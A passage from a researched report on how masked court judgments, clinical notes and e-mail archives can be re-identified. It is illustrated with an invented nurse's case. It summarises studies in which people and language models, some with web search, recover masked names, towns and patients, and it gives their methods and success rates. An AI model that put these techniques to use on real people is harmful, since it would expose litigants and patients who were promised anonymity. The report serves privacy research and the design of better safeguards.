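Techniques that keep part of the original protected details less well than those that keep nothing. The techniques may not explain the whole difference, though, because courts use different ones for different details. A role such as "the claimant" can only replace a party to the case, while initials often stand for towns, which were easier to recover. By the same calculation, the students recovered towns in about 19% of chances and the names of individuals in about 8%. The researchers also picked the decisions for variety, and some involved prominent people, so these rates are not estimates for German decisions in general.

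The students even recovered some passages that the court had blanked out completely. More than half of the reasons the researchers found for accepting an answer relied on unmasked facts that fitted only one candidate. Their example is an unnamed athlete who came fifth at a particular tournament in a given year, and who can be identified if the results are on the web.

An average attack took a student 33 minutes, including 16 on public sources, and cost about €7. A student working alone found an average of 45% of everything that could be confirmed for a decision, while four students together found 95%, at a cost of €28.

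### Why initials protect so little

An initial would supply 4.7 bits of information if all 26 letters were equally common, but it supplies less on average because some letters begin many more names than others. It would be little help in searching the whole population, but the rest of the judgment usually narrows the candidates to a much shorter list. A German court has jurisdiction over a known area, so if it writes "the town of B." and only one town in that area begins with B, the reader can identify the town. In one of the decisions that Deuber and colleagues checked, two towns began with the letter, but the text also gave the town's population, which showed which one was meant.

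People can be identified in the same way. A reader who has worked out that the judgment concerns one of the eight night nurses on a dialysis unit needs only three more bits of information to single her out, and the initials "I. T." will probably provide them. Some German courts have still dismissed complaints about poor masking on the grounds that reducing a name to initials is enough.

Random initials protect much better, but Evert warns that careless replacement can make the text inconsistent, for example when the dates no longer fit together. Evert's team prefers realistic invented names and shifts all dates by the same amount. Such replacements can also mislead attackers. In one of the team's tests, an attacker mistook an invented insurer for a real one whose name had the same form.

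### Press reports and parallel rulings

News and blog articles made up 23% of the sources the students cited. A reporter who attends a hearing may publish a party's age, job or name, and the court cannot control the article. Readers can then easily match the article to the ruling by the details they share. When Nyffenegger and colleagues linked rulings to Swiss newspaper articles by hand, they used case numbers and punishments such as ten years in prison. They typically needed several articles, because each described a different aspect of the person.

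Other rulings in the same dispute can also reveal masked details. Suppose the labour court masks the town and calls Ilse "the claimant", while the appeal court calls her "I. T." and leaves the town in. The case history connects the two texts, so a reader who has both knows her town, initials, job and illness. A newspaper report on the appeal may supply her full name.

When Deuber and colleagues verified the students' answers, a third of the evidence came from other rulings or from the attacked ruling itself, where a clerk had masked a name but missed one mention of it. In one case a party had posted the original decision online. The researchers recommend that all courts in a dispute follow the same masking rules, and that journalists respect them. They also suggest that clerks work in pairs, with one masking a decision and the other trying to identify the people in it.

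### A reasoning attack on the benchmark

Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, measured how much masked text a language model can restore when given documents to consult. They used 127 masked judgments from the Text Anonymization Benchmark. For each gap, a search program selected ten passages from a document collection, and Qwen3 4B, a small open-weight model, proposed the missing words. Each answer was inserted into the text before the next gap was filled, so an early answer could make later ones better or worse.

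The order in which the gaps are filled could therefore matter. Charpentier and Lison tried working from top to bottom and starting with the gaps where the model was most certain. They also combined the results of several orders by a weighted vote, which added up the probabilities the model had assigned to each proposed value for a gap and chose the value with the highest total. They then compared the ordinary model with a version trained to reason before it answers.

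Every experiment was run with each of two document collections. One contained general material, including court summaries, legal reports and artificial news articles about the cases. The other represented the worst case and included the original judgments. The table shows the percentage of gaps that the model filled exactly.

| Model and order | General material: direct identifiers | General material: quasi-identifiers | With originals: direct identifiers | With originals: quasi-identifiers |
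|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, top to bottom | 6.2 | 10.9 | 75.4 | 42.2 |
| Ordinary, vote | 6.9 | 15.2 | 76.9 | 46.3 |
| Reasoning, top to bottom | 6.1 | 13.7 | 81.3 | 49.0 |
| Reasoning, vote | 6.6 | 16.2 | 81.5 | 55.2 |

Reasoning and voting both helped, mostly with quasi-identifiers, but access to the originals made a far bigger difference. This worst case is normal for Strasbourg judgments, because the originals are on the court's website. German and Swiss courts keep theirs confidential, so the general columns are a closer guide to the risk there. Even those figures may be too high for an ordinary dispute, which gets no news coverage. But the model was small, and a larger one might do better. Many of the gaps were dates, so filling one doesn't necessarily identify anyone.

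### Language models and Swiss rulings

Nyffenegger and colleagues asked models directly for the masked names. Their main test used 7,673 rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court from 2019, and the court, which knows the real names, checked the plausible guesses. Only two models, both small and trained on legal text, identified anyone correctly, and they named the same person. Most other answers were blank or consisted of single letters or words copied from the ruling.

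The models did much better on masked Wikipedia biographies. With five guesses per page, GPT-4 matched some part of the person's name in 71% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 52%. But the researchers had masked only the name, and they had chosen long pages, which tend to be about well-known people. A model can often recognise a famous person's career from its training data, which may contain nothing about a party to a Swiss lawsuit.

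In a smaller test, models identified people only when they had access to news articles. The researchers found seven rulings in which they could identify the person by hand from press reports. Without the articles, no model named any of the seven people. With a searchable collection of about 2,000 articles, half of them unrelated to the cases, GPT-4 identified five and GPT-3.5 identified four. Only one of each model's answers was a full name.

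### Whether the Swiss result survives web search

The researchers concluded in 2023 that language models posed minimal risk for the vast majority of rulings, but this conclusion applied to models that could not search the web. Search-enabled models can now look for the articles themselves, which was the laborious part of the seven-ruling test. In Wen and Li's experiments with interviews, models identified the person in more than 88% of cases once that person had appeared in a search result. The Swiss result therefore no longer offers much reassurance to people whose cases were in the news.

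GPT-4's poor result on the main set of rulings is also weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers gave it only the 50 rulings on which other models had made the most reasonable guesses, and it always replied that the person was not in the text. They suspected privacy training might explain this. Wen and Li later found that telling models to respect privacy stopped them from naming people but not from finding them. Some configurations named nobody correctly, even though their searches had retrieved the right person for up to 62% of the interviews. A model's refusal to name someone therefore does not show that the text is safe.

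Ordinary masking may not help much against such a search. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li masked 53 interviews whose subjects a search-enabled model had already identified. They used Presidio, a common tool that detects names, dates and similar items. Attackers still identified 26 to 40 of the 53, depending on the model. When a language model rewrote the revealing passages instead, the number fell to between 0 and 7. A court could use this method only in part, because the court may make a decisive fact less specific but cannot replace it with a different one.

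No published study appears to have tested search-enabled models on a large set of masked court rulings. In the newest tests on real rulings, which Evert presented in October 2025, six human attackers had 35 minutes for each of ten German district-court judgments, chosen because they contained many risky quasi-identifiers. They identified no private individuals, but they did identify an insurance company from the format of its reference number and a city from the rents quoted in the judgment. They also produced many false matches, including a press report of a similar accident whose date was off by exactly one month.

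The team also masked 17 published judgments again, much more thoroughly. These came from more prominent cases, and earlier work had shown them to be vulnerable. Attackers still succeeded with a few, mostly because of press coverage. Together with the Swiss experiments, this suggests that publicity predicts a litigant's risk better than the number of details in the ruling does. However, ten judgments are too few to establish that ordinary litigants are safe, and a model with search could check far more rent tables and accident reports than a person can in 35 minutes.

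## Health records: what remains after the listed identifiers are removed

A hospital may not publish Ilse Tarrowby's discharge summary the way a court publishes its judgment. HIPAA does allow it to share or even sell the summary after removing the listed identifiers. The hospital would remove her name, record number and exact dates, but could leave in her age, occupation, diagnosis and the mention of her twin sister. Whether these details can identify her depends largely on who reads them.

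### What a clinical note contains

Clinical notes include discharge summaries, progress notes, nursing notes, letters between doctors, and reports on scans and tissue samples. *SHIELD* (Posada, Datta and colleagues, 2026) counted the identifiers in 1,381 notes from Stanford Medicine, chosen to cover many kinds of note and patient. The notes averaged about seven identifiers each, although half had no more than 146 words. Dates made up 34.7% of the identifiers and staff names 25.4%, while the names of patients, relatives and friends made up only 10.1%. The rest were hospitals, clinics and room numbers (9.0%), record and account numbers (7.1%), phone numbers (5.0%), addresses and places (4.4%), ages (3.5%), and e-mail and web addresses (0.8%).

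That count leaves out the patient's work, family and habits. In *Beyond De-Identification*, Baroud, Raithel and colleagues (2025) looked for these details in 100 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a collection of intensive-care records that researchers can use after registration and training. Its curators had already removed the listed identifiers. Two annotators marked whatever might still help relatives, acquaintances, hospital staff or strangers recognise the patient. They marked 6,199 passages, or about 62 per summary. The examples in the table are invented.

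| What the passage reveals | Example | Passages |
|---|---|---|
| Age or time | Fifth day after the operation | 4,006 |
| Wards and staff | Seen by the orthopaedic team | 1,421 |
| Family | Daughter makes decisions for her | 273 |
| Habits | Plays basketball every week | 144 |
| Appearance | Scar behind the right ear | 132 |
| Circumstances of an injury or incident | Drove into a rubbish container | 99 |
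| Work, money, criminal record | Retired police officer | 59 |
| Other unusual facts | Speaks a rare language | 33 |
| Missed or paraphrased identifiers | Lives in a halfway house | 32 |

The most common passages are probably the least dangerous. Few people outside the hospital could look up the hour of a blood test, but a bystander may remember a car hitting a rubbish container, and a newspaper may have reported it. Software also has more trouble with rare passages. A model that Baroud and colleagues trained found 97% of the references to time in its test set but only 23% of the circumstances. *DP-IPI* (2026) likewise attributes the difficulty to complicated wording and rarity. Tools can miss even names in unfamiliar notes. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a model that found 39% of the names in a set of nursing notes where dictionary-based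 tools found 97%.

### HIPAA's two routes

HIPAA offers two ways to de-identify health data. Under the simpler one, called Safe Harbor, the hospital must remove 18 categories of identifiers for the patient and the patient's relatives, employers and household members. It must also have no "actual knowledge" that the remaining information could identify the patient.

| Kind | Safe Harbor categories | In Ilse's summary |
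|---|---|---|
| Names and places | Names; places smaller than a state | Her name |
| Time | Dates, except the year, and ages over 89 | Birth, admission and discharge dates |
| Contact details | Telephone numbers; fax numbers; e-mail addresses; web addresses; IP addresses | None |
| Personal numbers | Social security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or licence numbers | Her record number |
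| Objects | Vehicle identifiers; device identifiers, such as a pacemaker's serial number | None |
| Body | Fingerprints and other biometric identifiers; full-face photographs | None |
| Everything else | Any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code | None, unless her job or illness counts as unique |

HHS's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* explains how to apply the list. The first three digits of a ZIP code may stay if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. Initials, which many German courts leave in their rulings, must be removed. The names of doctors and nurses may stay, because the list covers patients and their relatives, employers and household members, not hospital staff. The words "Newark, NJ" may also stay in a note if nobody can tell whether they refer to the patient's home or to the place of a car accident.

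The condition about actual knowledge covers cases that the list misses. HHS's examples include a patient whose record describes him as a former president of the state university, a woman who gave birth to so many children at once that the press reported it, and a patient whose relative is the researcher receiving the data and would recognise the sequence of operations. But a hospital does not have actual knowledge merely because it has read studies, such as those described below, showing that people can re-identify such data, so it can still rely on Safe Harbor.

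The alternative, Expert Determination, requires a person with suitable statistical training to conclude that the risk of identification is "very small" and to document why. HHS sets no numerical limit. The expert considers how stable a detail is, how distinctive it is, and whether the recipient could find it next to a name in another source. A birth date carries more risk than a blood sugar reading because it never changes and appears in many public registers. The expert may then remove details, make them less specific or alter them slightly. Some experts approve data only for a set time, because computers improve and new data sources appear. Unlike the Safe Harbor list, this method considers who will receive the data, so an expert might approve the same notes for a university but not for an insurer.

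Once data passes either test, it is no longer PHI, and HIPAA stops restricting its use. Stanford HAI's *De-Identifying Medical Patient Data Doesn’t Protect Our Privacy* (2021) describes a multibillion-dollar trade in such records. Nigam Shah, the Stanford professor whose views it presents, points out that patients' main protection is then the recipient's promise not to re-identify them. A few states, including California, have also banned re-identification.

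### The nurse's summary after Safe Harbor

Here is Ilse's discharge summary without the listed identifiers. Italics mark what could still help someone recognise her.

> XXXX (record no. XXXX, *born 1983*) is a *40-year-old female nurse who works nights*. She was admitted *in 2024* with leg weakness *ten days after a stomach infection*, and was diagnosed with *Guillain-Barré syndrome*. She received immunoglobulin for five days and was not ventilated. She went home *in 2024* with a walking frame and help from her *twin sister*. She is *not to work nights for six months*.

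Removing the listed identifiers would delete the sister's name but not the fact that Ilse has a twin. From Ilse's age and year of birth, a reader could also work out that she fell ill before her birthday that year.

If a record describes a 40-year-old nurse who developed a rare syndrome in a given year, it probably fits nobody else. Suppose that one person in 100,000 develops the syndrome each year, which means 90 new patients a year in a country of 9 million. If one resident in a hundred is a nurse, and nurses are no more likely than others to fall ill, the expected number of nurses among the 90 patients is about 0.9. If nurses' ages are spread evenly over 45 working years, the expected number of 40-year-old nurses is 0.02.

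A stranger who did this sum would still not know Ilse's name, because no public register lists people with Guillain-Barré syndrome. But a reader could link the summary to the court's judgment, which would give her name if the court had left it in. The hospital that treated Ilse is not the one that dismissed her, so it may never hear of the lawsuit. In that case it has no actual knowledge that the summary could identify her, and the summary satisfies Safe Harbor.

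### Two paths that masking leaves open

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Paradox of De-identification* that a longer list would not solve this problem. They explain why with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. In it, a patient's identity, which includes their home and occupation, affects sensitive details such as the birth date and ZIP code, medical facts such as the diagnosis, and seemingly harmless facts such as a hobby. All three kinds of information affect what the doctor writes.

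Masking cuts the arrow from the sensitive details to the note. Two indirect connections remain:

- note ← medical facts ← identity → sensitive details
- note ← harmless facts ← identity → sensitive details

A reader can use either the medical facts or the personal details left in a note to identify the patient, and then find the details that the hospital removed. In an example by Jiang and colleagues, a note with no birth date or ZIP code mentions that the patient is pregnant and loves dressage. The patient is therefore a woman of childbearing age who probably lives in a wealthy area. The hospital could delete the hobby, but researchers need the medical facts, which is the paradox that the paper's title refers to.

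The researchers collected 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients of NYU Langone, a New York hospital group. They masked identifiers in the notes with Philter, a widely used tool based mainly on rules and word lists. To measure how much information remained, they fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which of the city's five boroughs a patient lived in, or whether they lived elsewhere.

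They scored the predictions by AUC (area under the curve), which measures how well a model ranks people. The AUC for Brooklyn is the chance that the model rates a random patient who lives there as more likely to live there than a random patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect ranking gives 100%. The figures below are weighted averages over the six possible answers.

| What the model read | AUC |
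|---|---|
| Nothing (random guess) | 50.00% |
| The diagnosis only | 58.57% |
| The masked note | 78.35% |
| The original note | 82.78% |

The diagnosis alone is a weak clue. Masking the whole note lowered the score by only 4.43 points, so about 86% of the model's advantage over guessing remained. Jiang and colleagues conclude that most of the re-identification risk comes from content that hospitals consider safe to share.

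The figures support a narrower conclusion, because masking cannot lower the score much if the notes seldom say where patients live. An address would reveal the borough, so a score of 82.78% on the original notes suggests that few of them contained one, or that the model often failed to use it. In the Stanford notes, Posada and colleagues found only about one address or place name for every three notes. Some of the remaining signal may also come from identifiers that Philter missed, or from phrases typical of one of the group's three sites, neither of which is related to the patient's diagnosis or hobbies.

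### From a borough to a patient

Predicting a borough does not by itself identify a person, so Jiang and colleagues then simulated a full attack. They trained models to predict six attributes from the masked notes: sex, borough, the year and month of the note, whether the patient's ZIP code area was richer or poorer than the median, and whether the patient had public or private insurance. The models beat random guessing on all six after training on as few as 1,000 notes. They predicted sex correctly in more than 99.7% of cases, but did only slightly better than chance on the month.

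The simulated attacker looks up the predicted values in a database of patients, keeps everyone who matches, and picks one of them at random. For an uncertain attribute, the attacker can accept several values, such as the three likeliest boroughs. This makes it more likely that the group includes the right patient, but it also makes the group larger. The chance of success is

risk = (chance that the group contains the patient) × (1 ÷ size of the group)

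If the group contained the patient 17% of the time and had 50 members, the risk would be 0.17 ÷ 50, or 0.34%. This was the highest risk the researchers found after trying every combination of settings, and it equals about one patient in 300. An attacker who always guessed the most common values succeeded at most 0.0091% of the time, or about one in 11,000. The language model therefore made the attack about 37 times more effective, but the attack still failed more than 99% of the time.

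### How realistic the attacker is

This attacker has a database of every patient, with the attributes needed for matching, and a large set of notes from the same hospital, labelled with the correct answers, to learn from. Hardly anyone outside the hospital would have both. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge these assumptions but reply that real attackers can use voter lists and data stolen from health care companies. However, a voter list does not show who was a patient, what insurance they had or when a doctor wrote about them, so the groups of matching people would be much larger.

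The six attributes are also an odd test of Safe Harbor, because the rule allows a hospital to leave some of them in the text, including the patient's sex, the year of the note and the type of insurance. The model's near-perfect score on sex therefore shows little about whether masking works.

Other features of the test make the risk look too low. The attacker picks at random from the final group, whereas a real attacker would look for more clues. Jiang and colleagues therefore call their figure a conservative lower bound, and suggest that a much larger model with web search could compare the remaining candidates with social media. The experiments on interviews and forum posts described earlier make that plausible. The attacker also uses only six attributes, which omit the most distinctive parts of the text, such as Ilse's occupation and her twin. Those details would single her out far more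 effectively than her borough and insurance.

The 0.34% risk does not easily apply to other collections. With ten times as many patients in the database, each group would be about ten times as large and the risk about a tenth as high. Jiang and colleagues nevertheless apply the rate to the 278 million Americans who live in urban areas and estimate that more than 800,000 people are exposed. This estimate would hold only if the attacker had a separate patient list for each hospital, each about as long as the one in the test.

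### Matching notes to patient profiles

*DIRI* (Morris, Campion and colleagues, 2024) used the records of heart failure patients at Weill Cornell Medicine, also in New York, and gave the attacker a richer database. Each patient had a profile with up to 14 fields, including the record number, birth date, date of death, race and full address. One model converted each masked note into a list of numbers, and another did the same for each profile. The researchers trained the two together so that a note and its own patient's profile would produce similar numbers. The attacker then named the patient whose profile most closely matched the note.

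With almost no masking, the attacker matched about 90% of the notes to the right patient. The best of the three masking tools tested was a version of ClinicalBERT, a language model trained on medical text. It masked everything it classified as an identifier, which was more than 20% of the text, but the attacker still matched 9% of the notes correctly. The database held several thousand people, so a random guess would have been right less than 0.1% of the time.

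About half of the correct matches on heavily masked notes depended on quasi-identifiers. In one case, age, sex and home city were enough because nobody else in the database shared all three. The other half presumably included matches that relied on identifiers the tool had missed, so the 9% reflects both imperfect masking and the risk that would remain if masking were perfect.

The 9% figure is partly due to the choice of notes. For each patient, Morris and colleagues used the note that repeated the most profile fields near its beginning. In an early trial with each patient's first note instead, accuracy was 5%. The attacker also needed tens of thousands of other notes masked by the same tool for training. But a stronger model could probably match more patients, because this one sometimes chose the wrong patient with great confidence even though the record number was still visible in the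 note. The result is best read as a warning about what someone with the hospital's own patient list could do. Morris and colleagues propose the method as a check for hospitals to run before they share notes.

### Attacks on real health data

Both New York experiments were simulations by researchers with authorised access. *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) searched for attacks that had actually identified people and found 14, six of which involved health data.

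| First reported | Attacker | What the data holder had done | People identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Researcher, US | Removed names and addresses | 1 of 135,000 |
| 2006 | Researchers, US | No proper de-identification | 79% of 550 |
| 2006 | Expert witness, US | Kept only cancer type, ZIP code and date of diagnosis | 18 of 20 |
| 2007 | Broadcaster, Canada | Removed direct identifiers, possibly more | 1 |
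| 2009 | Researcher, Canada | Removed direct identifiers | 1 of 3,510 |
| 2010 | Researchers, US | Applied Safe Harbor | 2 of 15,000 |

The 2002 case is Sweeney's identification of the governor of Massachusetts. On average, the attacks on health data identified 34% of the records, with a margin of error from 0 to 74%. The average also combines attackers who wanted to identify as many people as possible with others who stopped at one. Only the study in the last row, which HHS commissioned, tested Safe Harbor. Its success rate of 0.013% is about a twenty-fifth of the rate that Jiang and colleagues calculated.

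El Emam and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too limited to show whether de-identification works. They also warned that unpublished attacks could shift the average either way, since failed attacks are less interesting to publish and data holders embarrassed by successful ones keep them quiet. Four years later, in *Correction*, El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2015) disclosed that El Emam had founded the company Privacy Analytics and that they all did consulting work on de-identification. These interests do not change the counts in the table, but they are a reason to be careful with the review's advice to keep de-identifying data by current methods.

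None of the six attacks used clinical notes, so the low re-identification rate for Safe Harbor comes from data without narrative text, which would not include details such as a twin sister or a night shift. *Proposal of a procedure to stratify the reidentification risk of medical data* includes a more recent literature search, up to November 2024, but it also concentrates on tables.

Nobody seems to have been harmed, which is a further reason for reassurance. Ford, Pillinger and colleagues (2025), in *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, cite an American study of breaches from 2019 to 2021, in which hackers and careless staff exposed more than 90 million health records. The study found no case of re-identification or harm. But most of those records came from hospital servers and e-mail accounts, not from de-identified research collections,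 so they are weak evidence of how well masking protects people. Ford and colleagues also know of no harm from MIMIC-III, which researchers have used for years, or from shared health data in the UK. This evidence is more relevant, although a patient whose colleague recognised her in a research file might never find out.

### Notes that never leave the building

Ford and colleagues, several of whom run or use British collections of clinical text, consider the risk very low as long as the notes stay in a secure data environment. This is a computer system where approved researchers can work with notes but cannot copy them out or bring in other data to match against them. They estimate the risk by multiplying three probabilities: that the software misses an identifier, that an attacker recognises it as real, and that an attacker gains access. The best tools miss 1 to 3% of identifiers, and Ford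 and colleagues put the other two probabilities close to zero.

The estimate of the second probability relies on two studies of invented replacement names, in which even clinicians reading their own institution's notes could hardly ever spot a real name. The studies are good evidence about names, but the clinicians were looking for missed identifiers, not trying to remember patients. A doctor who cannot tell whether "Ilse" is an invented name may still remember the patient from other details, such as that she was a night nurse and her twin took her home.

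The calculation also leaves out a danger that Ford and colleagues describe elsewhere in the same article. A patient's story can be unique even when the masking has missed no identifiers, as when someone lives on the fourteenth floor of a council block with a broken lift. They report that a team in Edinburgh searched a year of discharge summaries from three hospitals for such details. Some, such as a divorce or the ages of a patient's children, would not identify anyone on their own, but the risk grew when the team could link several records of one patient. A secure environment leaves these details in the notes but limits who can read them and what other information readers can compare them with. Its protection therefore depends more on the access rules than on the masking, and is lost when a hospital sells its notes or sends copies to others.

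### Strangers, relatives and data holders

A stranger would find it harder to identify someone from a clinical note than from a court judgment. Few people ever see a research collection of notes, and most illnesses, unlike lawsuits, leave no public record. The exceptions are events that may have been in the news, such as an accident, a crime or a very unusual birth.

People who know the patient could identify her much more easily. Ilse's sister would recognise the masked summary at once. So would Karin Wexcombe, whose payroll e-mails show that she knew when Ilse was away and why. Staff who treated Ilse could recognise the course of her illness.

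Organisations can also hold the named records needed to identify patients in de-identified data. An insurer, for example, knows its members' names, birth dates, treatments and treatment dates. El Emam and colleagues mention an unconfirmed story of a banker who compared loan applications with a cancer registry to find out which borrowers had cancer. An attacker of this kind has a financial reason to identify patients and does not need newspaper reports to do it.

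Such readers may already know the main fact in the note. Ilse's colleagues would recognise her because they know she had Guillain-Barré syndrome. They would then learn everything else she told her doctors, such as how much she drinks or whether she has ever had depression.

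## E-mail: senders, recipients and people who never wrote

E-mail often contains incidental personal data. Karin Wexcombe and Odo Pennimarsh, for example, mentioned Ilse Tarrowby's health while exchanging e-mails about staffing. The format adds more personal data, because every message includes names and addresses that its author may never have typed, and most replies repeat earlier messages.

### What each part of a message reveals

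| Part | What it can reveal | About whom |
|---|---|---|
| Header fields | Names, addresses, time, subject, the message it answers, sometimes an IP address | The sender and everyone copied in |
| E-mail address | Often a name and an employer | Its holder |
| Greeting | A first name or nickname, and how well the two know each other | The recipient |
| Body | Work, health, plans, opinions | Anyone |
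| Signature block | Full name, job title, employer, telephone number | The sender |
| Quoted replies | Everything in the earlier messages | Earlier writers and the people they mention |
| Forwarded threads | The same, plus who passed the thread on | People who did not expect the new reader |
| Attachments | CVs, contact lists, contracts, sick notes | Often people outside the conversation |

The address o.pennimarsh@staldwins.example contains an initial, a surname and the name of a hospital. Many employers use one format for all their staff, so people can often work out an address from a name, or a name from an address. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026), a study of leakage from language models, relies on this to derive a label for each person from the part of their Enron address before the @. Enron was an American energy company whose e-mail a regulator published in 2003. A model can also use the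 format to guess an address that it never memorised.

Masking software finds names more easily in some positions than in others. *CyberCane* (2026), which presents a system for detecting fraudulent e-mail, tested its masking tool on 200 messages containing invented identifiers. The tool caught 94.4% of the names that followed a contextual cue but only 79.8% of the others. Names are presumably easier to catch after a greeting than in the middle of a sentence, as in "Ilse's twin". Without a cue, the tool caught 57% of African first names and 96% of Arabic ones, though each group in the test contained only 20 to 45 names.

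Attachments can expose far more personal data than messages do. Intellekt, which made a privacy-reduced Enron release called *Enron FERC email corpus in native PST*, removed 0.08% of the messages and 0.9% of the attachments because of sensitive personal content. It removed most of those attachments because they contained home contact details. The 0.9% excludes another 34,554 attachments that Intellekt removed only because its software could not extract any text from them.

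### People who neither wrote nor received the message

Suppose St Aldwin's asks its staff for permission to train a drafting assistant on their mail, and Odo and Karin agree. Their consent does not cover Ilse, whose recovery they discussed, or her twin, who told Odo about it and may not work at the hospital. Leaving out Ilse's own mailbox would not help her, because the thread is in Odo's and Karin's.

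A mail archive includes many more people than the owners of its mailboxes. In *Layered Ego Networks in Email Communication*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) built a contact network from the complete mailboxes of 158 Enron employees. It included 11,660 correspondents whose mailboxes were not in the set, or about 74 for every mailbox owner. Some of these may be mailing lists or second addresses rather than separate people. But the count covers only people who were sent a message, not those the messages only mention.

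Many of the people exposed by the Enron release had little to do with the company's business. Techdirt's *Personal Emails To And From Enron Employees Online For Everyone To See* (2003) described intimate messages that outsiders had sent to employees. A former manager told MIT Technology Review (*The Immortal Life of the Enron E-mails*, 2013) that he was most disturbed to see staff complaints and evaluations of job candidates become public. One candidate he had interviewed was upset to find the evaluations in the release.

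### One signature, thirty copies

Quoting multiplies whatever a message contains. Suppose Odo and Karin exchange ten messages, each reply quotes all the earlier ones, and Odo writes messages 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 with his signature at the end. The signature in message 1 appears in all ten messages, the one in message 3 appears in the last eight, and so on:

10 + 8 + 6 + 4 + 2 = 30

A thread of n messages, where n is even and the two people take turns, contains n(n + 2)/4 copies of the first writer's signature. Doubling the thread from 10 messages to 20 nearly quadruples the number of copies, from 30 to 110.

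If the collection includes both people's mailboxes, the ten-message thread contributes 60 copies. Removing duplicate messages reduces the number to 30, but not to the five that Odo wrote, because each of the ten messages is different. To reach five, someone preparing the mail for training would also have to detect and cut the quoted text. Language models memorise repeated text more readily, so the extra copies raise the risk of leakage.

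Repetition also makes masking harder. If a reviewer has a 1% chance of missing each copy of a telephone number, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of missing at least one of 30 copies is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. Software's mistakes are less independent because it tends to treat identical text identically, but line breaks and quotation marks vary from copy to copy. When several people share the work, they may also mask the copies differently.

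### Recognising people by whom they write to

Replacing every name with a code leaves the pattern of contacts intact. In masked e-mail from St Aldwin's hospital, Person 9 might write to the same eight people every few days, usually about night shifts, and Person 3 might write to every manager before payday. A reader with the hospital's staff list could guess that Person 9 manages the dialysis unit and Person 3 works in payroll. Each correct guess makes that person's contacts easier to identify.

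Singling out one of 1,000 employees takes about 10 bits of information. Knowing which of 20 already identified colleagues someone writes to could supply up to 20 bits, but in practice it supplies far fewer because people on the same team write to mostly the same colleagues. An e-mail archive also shows how often people write, when they write and who answers, which can supply more.

Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov ran the classic test of this kind of attack in *De-anonymizing Social Networks* (2009). They tried to match the network of who followed whom on Twitter, without names, to the network of contacts on Flickr, a photo-sharing site. They started with 150 people whose accounts on both sites they already knew. Their program then looked for unmatched accounts connected to the same matched people in both networks, paired the best candidates, and repeated the search with the larger set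 of matches.

The researchers could verify roughly 27,000 people as members of both sites. The program matched 31% of them correctly and 12% incorrectly, and left the rest unmatched, even though fewer than 15% of these people's relationships appeared in both networks. The attack needed no profile details or message text, so masking names would not have stopped it.

An attacker who wants to do the same to a company's mail needs a second, named network that overlaps with it. Outsiders seldom have one, though organisation charts and professional networking sites can supply part of it. MIT Technology Review reports that researchers working on the Enron mail, where the names were visible, mapped senders and recipients to the company's structure. An employee who reads a masked archive of mail from their own workplace already knows much of its structure.

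### Recognising people by how they write

Habits such as writing "kindly revert" or never using capital letters can help identify who wrote an e-mail. Stylometry measures such habits, and *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) combines it with a language model. The program measures features such as sentence length, punctuation and the share of words used only once. It gives the numbers to GPT-4.1, which judges whether two texts have the same author. Zhang and Zhang tested it on news articles, half by the suspected authors and half by other people.

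The table shows the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The program had up to 500 earlier articles by each suspect.

| Suspected authors | F1 score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.827 |
| 3 | 0.595 |
| 10 | 0.363 |

With a single suspect, a simpler comparison of the texts' general content scored 0.500. The measurements therefore helped considerably, but the attack weakened quickly as the list of suspects grew. Without a list of suspects, the program searched a prepared database of journalists. It ranked the right one first for 7.8% of the articles and in the top three for 15.6%. When it searched the web for candidates instead, it identified nobody.

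Rewriting the articles to remove the most telling writing habits reduced the score for one suspect to 0.561 and the top-three rate to 1.2%. With ordinary paraphrasing, the score for one suspect was higher, at 0.762.

E-mail is in some ways an easier target than news, because the suspects in a masked company archive may all belong to a single department, and the attacker can learn each person's style from any messages that still carry a name. The Enron employees studied by Di Cursi and colleagues had sent an average of about 580 distinct messages each, and Zhang and Zhang found little further benefit beyond about 300 samples. But most e-mails are far shorter than articles, and the text they quote was written by someone else, so how well the method works on e-mail is an open question.

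### How Enron's mail became public

Enron collapsed in 2001. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) obtained a large part of its e-mail while investigating whether companies had manipulated energy prices in the western United States. According to FERC's *Third Order on Re-Release of Data Removed from Public Accessibility* (2004), the commission announced on 5 March 2003 that it intended to publish the evidence and allowed a week for comments. Enron did not respond. On 21 March the commission gave companies and individuals three more days to point out personal information in personnel records. One company did so, but Enron did not.

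The commission published the evidence on 26 March, including more than 1.6 million e-mails from 2000 to 2002. Two days later Enron filed the first of seven requests to remove material, and worried employees began calling the commission's hotline. On 7 April the commission took all of Enron's e-mails offline. Its staff then reviewed the 124,697 documents that someone had asked it to withhold. The commission marked 29,085 of them (23%) for permanent removal in three orders, because they contained social security numbers, home telephone numbers, performance evaluations, personal photographs or other material unrelated to the investigation.

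Documents that nobody had objected to went back online without this review. Protection therefore depended on knowing about the release and complaining in time. Current employees had some chance of doing so, but a job applicant or an employee's former neighbour had very little.

Leslie Kaelbling of MIT bought the raw Enron files from a government contractor for $10,000, and researchers there and elsewhere turned them into a usable collection. "The Enron corpus" now refers to several datasets. Klimt and Yang (2004), in *Introducing the Enron Corpus*, started with 619,446 messages from 158 users and removed computer-generated folders. The version distributed by Carnegie Mellon University has about half a million messages. According to the Library of Congress's *Enron Email Dataset* (2015), this version has no attachments, and its curators deleted some messages at employees' request. Larger versions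 with attachments came from EDRM, which sets standards for handling electronic evidence in lawsuits.

### Ten years of missed identity numbers

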